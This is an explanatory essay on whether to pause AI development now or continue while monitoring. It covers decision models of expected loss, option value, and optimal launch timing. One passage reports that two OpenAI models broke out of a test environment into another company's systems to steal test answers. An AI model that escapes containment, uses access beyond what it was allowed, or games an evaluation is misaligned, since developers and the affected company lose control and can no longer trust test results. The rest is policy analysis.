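# How the predictability of AI capability jumps changes the value of pausing

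## Pausing now or continuing while ready to stop

A pause in AI development is a temporary halt, by one developer or many, to developing more capable AI models. People who propose one usually fear that a coming model will cross a danger threshold, the capability level at which it could cause catastrophe if safeguards are not ready. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies or when a model will reach it. A halt would also delay the help these systems give to healthcare and scientific research, and rivals may not stop. A developer or government that takes the danger seriously therefore has to decide whether to stop now or continue until some sign shows that the danger is close.

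Whether to pause now or continue while ready to stop depends largely on how predictable AI progress is. Waiting to pause adds little risk if dangerous abilities arrive gradually and tests detect them early. But if those abilities arrive suddenly and nobody foresaw them, the first sign of them may come too late.

### The three options

The simplest option is to continue development without watching for danger, so that no test result could change the plan. This is mainly a baseline for judging the alternatives, but a developer can also end up there by accident if its tests miss the danger or it ignores results that reveal it.

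The opposite course is to pause now, before any particular sign appears. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and signal seriousness to China, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. In the LessWrong discussion of *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from uncertainty alone, arguing that because the risk is high and poorly understood, all training should stop until developers have agreed on rules.

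The policy of continuing and monitoring falls between these. The developer keeps working while testing for danger, and is ready to start a triggered pause, which begins only when an agreed warning sign appears. The funder Open Philanthropy discusses such arrangements as "if-then commitments". People who disagree about the pace of AI can sign the same commitment, because it takes effect only when a model meets the threshold, but this relies on accurate tests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a looser version of this view. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that his company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, a change of belief that outsiders will find harder to check than a test score.

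The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Continuing while monitoring is an attempt to avoid this dilemma by deciding in advance how much evidence is enough to justify stopping. It works only if that evidence appears early enough for someone to act on it before the harm occurs.

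The choice became practical in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to stop yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the policy analyst Peter Wildeford had talked to many of them and found that they do not want a pause but do want to be able to have one. They turned to government because of competition. Axios'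 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. The statement is therefore closest to continuing and monitoring, while admitting that the tools for a collective slowdown do not exist yet, although OpenAI had by then already interrupted some of its own training.

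### How developers build and test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers build it in two main stages. In pretraining, they feed the model an enormous body of text and other data, and it gradually gets better at predicting that data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. The result is called a base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, because the better a system predicts what comes next in a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. In his account, most other techniques harness the intelligence that pretraining creates.

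Much of the next stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they do not. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that post-training teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly the base model predicts held-out text, meaning text that developers kept out of its training. The model reads the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average penalty for the tokens that actually came next:

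L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens. The loss, also called log-perplexity, would be zero for perfect prediction, so lower is better. A loss of 0.7, in natural logarithms, corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which is on average the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The loss depends on the text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token without making its models any better.

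A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss, or some other score, from compute, data and model size. One simple form is L = E + A/Cᵇ, where L is loss, C is compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and researchers estimate A and b from completed training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times more compute would shrink the gap above the floor by about 11 per cent. A developer with a good formula can estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This forecast does not cover what reinforcement learning adds.

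Loss also doesn't measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Developers test for this with dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a biological example in which testers ask novices to simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and then measure how much access raises their success rate. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name worrying capabilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about development or release.

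OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

### What a halt covers, and who can order it

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates three phases in a model's life: research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems) and external deployment. Halting each phase removes a different part of the risk.

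Blocking release limits misuse by the public, but the company still runs the model internally and keeps working on its successor. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan reports that one of them was an unreleased research system, which OpenAI said it had never intended to release. A ban on releases would not have affected that system. The same summer, the US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted access to finished models, so they were not pauses in development.

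Halting training restricts more, but a partial halt also leaves gaps. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a rule that stops developers from training base models with lower loss. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter systems despite the rule. Research on better algorithms would also continue. A halt can also apply to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

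A single developer can stop only its own work. A government can bind every developer in its territory, but binding developers elsewhere takes an agreement between governments. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. This includes slowing down as well as stopping. The party that sees the warning may not be the one able to act on it. For example, Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

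### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call AI progress unpredictable may be talking about when the next gain will come, how large it will be, which abilities it will bring, or what level of ability is dangerous. A forecaster can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

Uncertainty about timing is the most familiar kind. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent, and generalist forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. A disagreement that large leaves a safety team unsure how much time it has.

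The size of a capability gain can surprise even people who track pretraining loss, the right quantity for base models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so anyone forecasting from loss alone would have expected almost no difference. This was a capability jump, meaning a gain much larger than the previous trend would give for the same step in time, compute or training loss. A gain can be a jump when plotted against one of these measures but not another.

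Developers may be able to predict the size of a capability gain without knowing which abilities it will bring, so they may have no tests ready for those abilities. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them today.

OpenAI had a more specific warning about its Astra model. On August 18, 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the coming model might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it did. The company had foreseen which ability would improve and that it might cross the threshold, whether or not Astra's overall gain was large enough to count as a jump.

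The capability level at which a model becomes seriously dangerous is a separate unknown, because it depends on the world as well as on the model. For example, the same hacking skill does less damage where defenders have patched their software. A written threshold such as OpenAI's is a company's best judgement of where serious danger begins, and the true level could be lower or higher.

Steady progress is therefore not automatically safe. Suppose that a model's score rises by two points a month from 50, exactly as forecasters predicted, and that catastrophe becomes possible at 61. The score is 60 in the fifth month and 62 in the sixth. The developer crosses the threshold without warning, even though every forecast was right, because nobody knew where the threshold was. Something like this has happened with a harmless ability. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in January that two recent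 models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which they could solve much harder coding problems. That is one user's impression, but it describes the pattern well. A warning band would help in such a case. This is a range of capability just below the danger threshold in which tests can show that the threshold is near.

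### Four kinds of progress

How much a developer can learn in advance varies with the course that progress takes.

| Kind of progress | Course of capability | What an observer can know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Each step adds about as much as the one before | Roughly when the next gain will come and how large it will be |
| Accelerating | Gains grow larger or come closer together | The direction of travel, though the old trend puts dates too late |
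| Sudden jump, foreseen | One step adds far more than the trend | That a large gain is coming, though perhaps not which abilities |
| Sudden jump, unforeseen | One step adds far more than the trend | Nothing specific until someone tests the new model or method |

In the OECD scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report*, AI progress may stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, and the report treats all four as plausible. The scenarios describe speed over several years, so they do not make the distinction essential to a decision about pausing, which is whether people saw a jump coming.

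*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's own figures for the log-perplexity of its models on a fixed set of held-out code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, some seven times faster, after a break in February 2026. OpenAI's models would take about eleven months to pass through Pachocki's window from 0.7 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, and less than seven weeks at the later one. A developer that tested for dangerous capabilities once a quarter would have had three or four chances to catch a warning in that window at the earlier rate. At the later rate it could miss the window altogether, and a steep but continuous rise in capability would then look like a jump.

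Some sudden gains do not require a new model. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report*, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. A halt to training would not have prevented this, because the improvement came from how people used the models. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. If a dangerous ability did arrive this way, with no earlier sign in tests, a developer that was ready to pause would be no better protected at that moment than one that had never tested for it.

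## How much a warning is worth

A developer that continues and monitors can miss a real danger, or a false alarm can make it stop unnecessarily. A small decision model can weigh these losses against the losses from pausing immediately. The model covers one scale-up, a single step from today's AI systems to a substantially more capable one. It compares the three options by expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

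### A model of one scale-up

Let p be the probability that the next scale-up is dangerous, and L the loss if it is dangerous and nobody has prepared. A pause causes a loss of c, whether or not it turns out to be necessary, because it delays useful products and research. Pause effectiveness, e, is the fraction of the expected catastrophe loss removed by safety work done during the pause, so a dangerous scale-up after a pause still carries an expected loss of (1−e)L.

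Two more numbers describe the tests. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a developer notices a real danger early enough to pause before it does harm. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that a warning appears when there is no danger.

| Policy | Loss if the scale-up is dangerous | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Continue blindly | L | 0 |
| Pause now | c + (1−e)L | c |
| Continue and monitor | c + (1−e)L with probability d, otherwise L | c with probability f, otherwise 0 |

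Weighting the two columns by p and 1−p gives the expected losses:

Continue blindly: pL

Pause now: c + p(1−e)L

Continue and monitor: pL − pd(eL − c) + (1−p)fc

The loss with monitoring equals the loss from continuing without it, minus what detection saves, plus the cost of pauses triggered by false alarms. A pause that begins in time avoids a loss of eL but costs c, so it saves eL − c.

Suppose that the scale-up has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous (p = 0.10) and that the loss from a catastrophe, L, is 100, so that every other loss is a percentage of it. A pause causes a loss of 3 and removes half the danger (e = 0.5), and one harmless scale-up in ten sets off an alarm (f = 0.1). These numbers are only illustrative. The expected loss from continuing blindly is 10. The expected loss from pausing now is 8, with 3 from the pause itself and 5 from the remaining danger.

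If the tests catch 80 per cent of real dangers in time, monitoring has a loss of 6.51, the lowest of the three policies. If they catch only 30 per cent, its loss is 8.86 and pausing now is better. The two policies tie when the tests catch about 48 per cent (d = 0.48).

### When silence is reassuring

Pausing is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above c/(eL), which is 3/50, or 6 per cent, with these numbers. The developer starts at 10 per cent, so without a test it should pause. A test helps only if its result can lower that probability below 6 per cent, which explains the tie.

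Of 1,000 scale-ups like this one, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. Tests that catch 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones raise 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. They raise no alarm in the other 830 cases, of which only 20 are dangerous. If the tests raise no alarm, the probability of danger therefore falls from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent, and the developer can reasonably go on.

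Tests that catch 30 per cent of dangers raise no alarm in 880 cases, of which 70, or 8 per cent, are dangerous. That is still above the 6 per cent threshold for pausing, so the developer should pause whether or not an alarm sounds, and might as well do so at the start. The probability of danger without an alarm falls to 6 per cent when tests catch 48 per cent of dangers (d = 0.48).

A developer that wants to monitor therefore has to show both a clean test result and that the tests would probably have found the danger if there had been one. If d equals f, an alarm carries no information, and monitoring is equivalent to choosing at random whether to pause. If d is lower than f, an alarm is evidence against danger, and a developer that obeys it does worse than one that pauses equally often at random.

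### The value of a perfect forecast

With a perfect forecast, which catches every danger and raises no false alarms (d = 1 and f = 0), the expected loss would be 5.3. The best policy without any forecast or test is to pause now, which has an expected loss of 8, so the perfect forecast is worth 2.7. Decision theorists call this difference the expected value of perfect information. The tests with an 80 per cent detection rate are worth 1.49, a little over half as much.

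All of the 2.7 comes from avoiding unnecessary pauses, which saves 3 in the 90 per cent of cases where the scale-up is harmless. The forecast makes nobody safer than an immediate pause would, because a developer that pauses now also pauses in every dangerous case. It would prevent harm only if the developer would otherwise have continued, and in that case it would be worth p(eL − c).

Even with perfect foresight, a loss of 5.3 remains, mostly from catastrophes that the pause fails to prevent. Using the pause better can therefore reduce the loss more than forecasting better. If safety work during a pause removed 80 per cent of the danger instead of half, the loss from pausing now without a forecast would be 5.

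### When a pause achieves little

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes conservative limits on AI development because the field "lacks reliable methods to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities". The model provides a way to test whether unpredictability supports such limits.

If a pause removes only 10 per cent of the danger and the other numbers stay the same, pausing now has an expected loss of 12, with 3 from the pause and 9 from the remaining danger. Continuing blindly still has an expected loss of 10. An immediate pause is now the worse choice even though the developer can predict the danger no better than before, so unpredictability alone does not justify a pause. With these values of p, L and c, pausing immediately is better than continuing blindly only if it removes more than 30 per cent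 of the danger.

Monitoring loses most of its value too. A pause is now worthwhile only when the probability of danger is above 30 per cent, and an alarm from tests with a 30 per cent detection rate raises that probability to 25 per cent. A developer that promised to pause after such alarms would expect to lose 10.06, slightly more than if it ignored them. The expected loss is 9.71 with an 80 per cent detection rate and 9.3 with a perfect forecast.

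The proposal argues that a pause would achieve more than this because a substantial one would let humanity proceed carefully instead of rushing. Much of the argument depends on that premise, and the proposal concedes that a short pause, of five years for example, might not be enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) argues that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how productive that research is.

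### Which results depend on the numbers

Each row below changes one number and leaves the others at their starting values. The last column gives the detection probability above which monitoring is the best of the three policies.

| Change | Continue blindly | Pause now | Monitor, d = 0.8 | Monitor, d = 0.3 | d needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 6.51 | 8.86 | 0.48 |
| p = 0.05 | 5 | 5.5 | 3.41 | 4.58 | 0.12 |
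| p = 0.20 | 20 | 13 | 12.72 | 17.42 | 0.77 |
| c = 1 | 10 | 6 | 6.17 | 8.62 | 0.83 |
| c = 6 | 10 | 11 | 7.02 | 9.22 | 0.12 |
| f = 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 7.59 | 9.94 | 0.71 |
| e = 0.1 | 10 | 12 | 9.71 | 10.06 | 0.39 |

The ranking of the policies depends on the inputs. Doubling the chance of danger from 10 to 20 per cent raises the detection rate monitoring needs from 48 to 77 per cent, and halving it lowers the required rate to 12 per cent. The required rate also rises when a pause sacrifices less, because there is less to gain from avoiding it. Two people can therefore agree on how good the tests are and still disagree about whether to rely on them.

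A few results hold for any numbers. An immediate pause beats blind continuation only when peL is greater than c. L and c affect the ranking only through their ratio. A forecast cannot raise the expected loss of a developer that is free to ignore it, but committing to always obey a bad alarm can.

The model also assumes that an immediate pause and a triggered pause are equally effective, but a triggered pause may be less effective or more effective. If it removes only 30 per cent of the danger, monitoring has an expected loss of 8.11 even with an 80 per cent detection rate, and pausing now is slightly better. If researchers learn more from the stronger model and a triggered pause removes 70 per cent, the expected loss from monitoring is 4.91.

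The risk of missing a danger accumulates over repeated scale-ups. If each scale-up has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and tests miss one danger in five, the chance of an undetected danger is 2 per cent per scale-up. Over ten independent scale-ups, the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent.

### Option value

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, starting with decisions about land. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and work by Claude Henry developed what economists now call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

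Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest case. A planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone and decide again later, when its future value has become clear. Development is permanent. A planner who ignores the chance to learn compares the average value of developed land with the average value of preserved land. One who expects to learn will pick the better use in each case, and the difference is the option value:

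Option value = E[max(developed, preserved)] − max(E[developed], E[preserved])

Here E means the average over all possible outcomes. Suppose preserved land will be worth 5, and developed land will be worth 12 or 0 with equal chances. Development is worth 6 on average, which looks better than 5. But a planner who waits to learn which gets 12 half the time and 5 the other half, or 8.5 on average. The option is therefore worth 8.5 minus 6, or 2.5, and its value can never be negative.

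The value of a perfect forecast in the scale-up model is calculated the same way, with losses in place of benefits. Someone with this forecast would pause before a dangerous scale-up, losing 53, and continue with a harmless one, losing 0. The average loss is 5.3, compared with 8 for the best policy without the forecast.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that can build a factory now or next year may gain by waiting, even if the factory would be profitable on average, because next year it will know the price of its product. Fisher argues that their option value is formally equivalent to the environmental one. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two: quasi-option value measures only the value of learning once the land has been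 preserved, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures the net value of preserving it.

Both versions come with conditions. Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns in the meantime and can still act on the information. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the theory to companies adopting AI, adds that an option requires a credible right, a limited downside and a real decision later. A developer that plans to pause "if necessary" may have none of these. Competition may prevent it from stopping, and if the scale-up itself causes the catastrophe, the downside has no limit.

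### Irreversible losses on both sides

Option value can favour pausing, because a developer can end a pause but nobody can undo a catastrophe. But in environmental economics, *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". Environmental damage may be permanent, which is a reason to act early. A policy to prevent it also has costs that society cannot recover, such as money spent on equipment for power stations, which is a reason to wait for better information before adopting it. According to the economist Sims, the irreversible economic costs often have the larger effect.

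A pause in AI development can also do irreversible harm. People can die waiting for a treatment that the pause delays, and a developer or country that loses its lead to a less careful rival may never regain it. These risks are small for a pause of a few weeks and large for one of ten years. Option value is therefore a reason to avoid whichever commitment is harder to undo, which is sometimes the pause rather than the scale-up.

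How fast people learn about a risk, compared with how fast it approaches, also matters. In a climate example from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting to cut emissions can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while acting early is better if they learn slowly and a tipping point may be near. By the same logic, a developer has a stronger case for monitoring when its tests are improving faster than its models are approaching the danger threshold.

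### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

A pause creates option value only if people learn something during it, and economists who have modelled AI disagree about how that learning would happen. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the dangers of a new technology as time passes, however widely people use it. They also assume that if a disaster happens, some sectors of the economy can't go back to the old technology. Under these assumptions gradual adoption is best, because each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none will come. When the possible damage is large, faster improvement in the technology can make slower adoption best, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities.

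*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms come to light only through use, so society learns nothing about them by waiting. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage worth 4 in each period. Adopting it loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But full adoption reveals whether it is harmful, and if society can then withdraw it, the second period is worth 0.7 on average, or 0.63 after a 10 per cent discount for delay. Adoption therefore gains 0.43 on average over the two periods. If society could not withdraw the technology, adopting it would lose 0.38 on average.

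The two models differ mainly in the harms they suit. Gans considers problems such as misinformation and lost jobs, which people can observe on a small scale and partly correct. After an irreversible catastrophe, there is no second period in which to use the lesson. Testing before release lets regulators learn by doing with less at stake. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that regulators first decide whether a system should go through a controlled trial, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Such a trial helps only if the danger comes from release rather than from training or internal use.

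Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They show that an adaptive speed limit can give the best worst-case result for a regulator who is unsure how firms learn. Such a limit caps how far a technology may scale up in each period, and the cap changes as evidence comes in. Holding back today lets the regulator halt later at a lower level of capability, but it delays the technology's benefits.

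Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from further scaling. The point about scaling is fair, but the absence of harm is weaker evidence than it seems. In the scale-up model with the starting numbers, a developer that continues blindly follows the worst of the three policies but still avoids catastrophe nine times out of ten.

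### Expecting better information

It isn't obvious how the prospect of better tests should affect a developer's caution today, as Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. He compared people who face the same uncertainty but expect different amounts of information before their next decision. He defined one source of information as better than another if everyone who might use it would do at least as well with it as with the other.

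When one choice is wholly irreversible, the prospect of learning more can make a person less likely to choose it, but never more likely. Someone who commits completely cannot use later information, so the value of committing doesn't depend on how good that information will be. The flexible choice becomes more valuable as the information improves.

Less extreme choices can shift in either direction. In Epstein's example, a saver who will soon learn more about the return on an investment has a reason to save more, to exploit the information, but also a reason to save less, because better-informed investing makes the future less worrying. Which reason is stronger depends on the saver's attitude to risk. In Epstein's model, savers with relative risk aversion below 1 save more, those above 1 save less, and those at exactly 1 save the same amount.

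Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar ambiguity for pollutants that build up over time. Society may "learn then act", waiting to cut back until scientists know how bad the damage is, or "act then learn", cutting back early because later exposure will be riskier. They show that the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence, meaning how strongly they save against future risk, is more than twice their aversion to risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised, but not in all.

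Both effects appear in the scale-up model. With the starting numbers and a 30 per cent detection rate, a developer should pause now. If it learns that tests with an 80 per cent detection rate will be ready before the scale-up whether or not it pauses, it should monitor instead, so better information makes it less cautious today.

If a pause instead carries a loss of 6, the best policy is to go ahead with the weak tests, for a total loss of 9.22. The strong tests would lower that to 7.02, so if they will be ready only after a short wait, the developer should delay the scale-up as long as waiting adds less than 2.2. Here better information makes the developer more cautious. A promise that evaluations will soon improve therefore supports continuing only if they will improve in time for the model in question.

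### The expected-value argument for pausing

Supporters of a pause often argue that the stakes alone justify one. In a calculation common in online forums, superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people in every way) has a 50 per cent chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance if it arrives in 2100, because researchers would have had time to learn how to control it. A good outcome is worth $10²⁶ and a bad one −$10¹⁸, relative to a future in which AI never passes human intelligence. The delay costs $10²⁴ in lives and suffering, only 1 per cent of the value of a good outcome. The expected value is therefore about $5 × 10²⁵ for the early date and about $7 × 10²⁵ for the late one.

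The arithmetic is correct. With these stakes, a delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by about half a percentage point.

Setting the value of a future without superintelligence at zero seems to assume that this future is safe, when civilisation might permanently collapse without the help such an AI could give. Changing the zero point does not answer this objection, because it shifts the value of both dates equally. The case for waiting is weakened by the chance of a collapse during the delay that an earlier superintelligence would have prevented. That chance would have to reach about 28 per cent to cancel the advantage of waiting until 2100, but only 8 per cent if waiting raised the chance of success just from 50 to 55 per cent.

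Other critics doubt that the bad outcome is so bad, since AIs that replaced humanity might lead valuable lives. This objection changes the answer only for someone who thinks such a future would be worth at least 95 per cent as much as the good one. Anyone who fears a future full of suffering has a reason to weigh the bad outcome more heavily.

The objection about people alive today is harder to answer. Nearly all of the $10²⁶ belongs to people who do not exist yet. Someone who counts only the present population would reject a delay until 2100, because most of these people would die of other causes first, and a 20-point improvement in the odds would not make up for that. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so if AI could have saved all of them, even a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to break even. People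 who give full weight to every future life have calculated that lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years, a conclusion that many others refuse to take literally. Whether a long pause is worthwhile therefore depends on how much future lives should count, an ethical judgement that is built into the calculation.

The calculation also leaves out a third option, continuing while monitoring. In the scale-up model's terms, its inputs are roughly p = 0.5, e = 0.4 and a pause that costs 1 per cent of L. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, monitoring would beat an immediate pause only if tests caught about 98 per cent of real dangers in time. Someone who accepts the forum's numbers should therefore distrust monitoring as well as racing ahead. If the chance of disaster were 10 per cent instead of 50, a detection rate of 79 per cent would be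 enough.

The 20-point gain is the most doubtful input. Critics argue that safety researchers made little progress in the years before they had capable models to study, so they might learn much less during a halt than its supporters hope. If 66 more years raised the chance of success by less than half a point, the same calculation would favour the earlier date.

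## What a pause buys and what delay costs

In the scale-up model, pause effectiveness (e) and the loss from a pause (c) are fixed numbers, but in practice both grow with the length of the pause. Each extra month gives safety researchers more time to lower the risk, but also adds to what people lose by waiting. Whether to pause, and for how long, depends on how quickly the risk falls compared with how quickly the losses grow.

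### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would give people alive today the longest expected lives. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks superintelligence could develop treatments for ageing and disease that would prevent most deaths.

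In his simplest version, the only choice is to launch now or never. People have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch goes well, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability that it goes badly, launching gives people longer lives on average if

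(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The cut-off is this high because of the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to each life, it would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is no argument against a pause, because a pause delays the launch and does not rule it out. Bostrom therefore adds time to the model. People die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The probability that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research advances, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). A person's expected remaining years are then

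E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The part before the plus sign counts the years lived before the launch. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The best launch date is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this comes out negative. Some of the resulting waits are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
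|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits before launch make the most sense when safety progress is moderately fast. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little and people keep dying in the meantime, while if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

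When safety research is slow, the best launch date also depends heavily on attitudes to time and risk. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch now, but someone who discounts future years by 3 per cent annually should wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, that person should launch now, and adding a moderate aversion to risk makes the best wait 4.4 years. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year instead, the same changes only move the best wait between 6.7 and 11.3 years.

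### Counting future generations

Bostrom leaves out people not yet born. The alternative, which he calls the impersonal view, gives weight to everyone who might ever live. He has argued since 2003 that on this view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. The main danger in waiting is then that something else, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first.

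Damon Binder modelled this trade-off in 2021. Let a(t) be the chance that a launch in year t succeeds, and b the yearly rate of extinction from other causes. The chance that humanity both survives until the launch and succeeds is e^(−bt) × a(t), which is highest when

a′(t)/a(t) = b

Binder's condition, which Bostrom cites, is to wait as long as the chance of success grows each year by a larger percentage than background risk takes away.

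Binder's condition and Bostrom's formula can give very different waits. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk, safety research lowers that risk by a tenth each year, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year. Binder's condition gives a wait of about 29 years, by which time the launch risk is just under 1 per cent. With the same launch risk and safety progress, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months, when the risk is still 19 per cent.

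Even a little concern for future people makes a much longer delay worthwhile. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In the same example, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and could still expect to live about 1,000 years. The risk at launch would fall to about 6 per cent, but at the model's death rate about a quarter of today's population would die during the wait.

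Another commenter objected that the choice of ethical view determines the answer before the modelling starts. That is largely true of the launch date, but people on both sides still need to know how fast safety research works, because they have to weigh that speed against a yearly loss from waiting.

### Moving fast and then pausing

Safety research may progress unevenly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Until it exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

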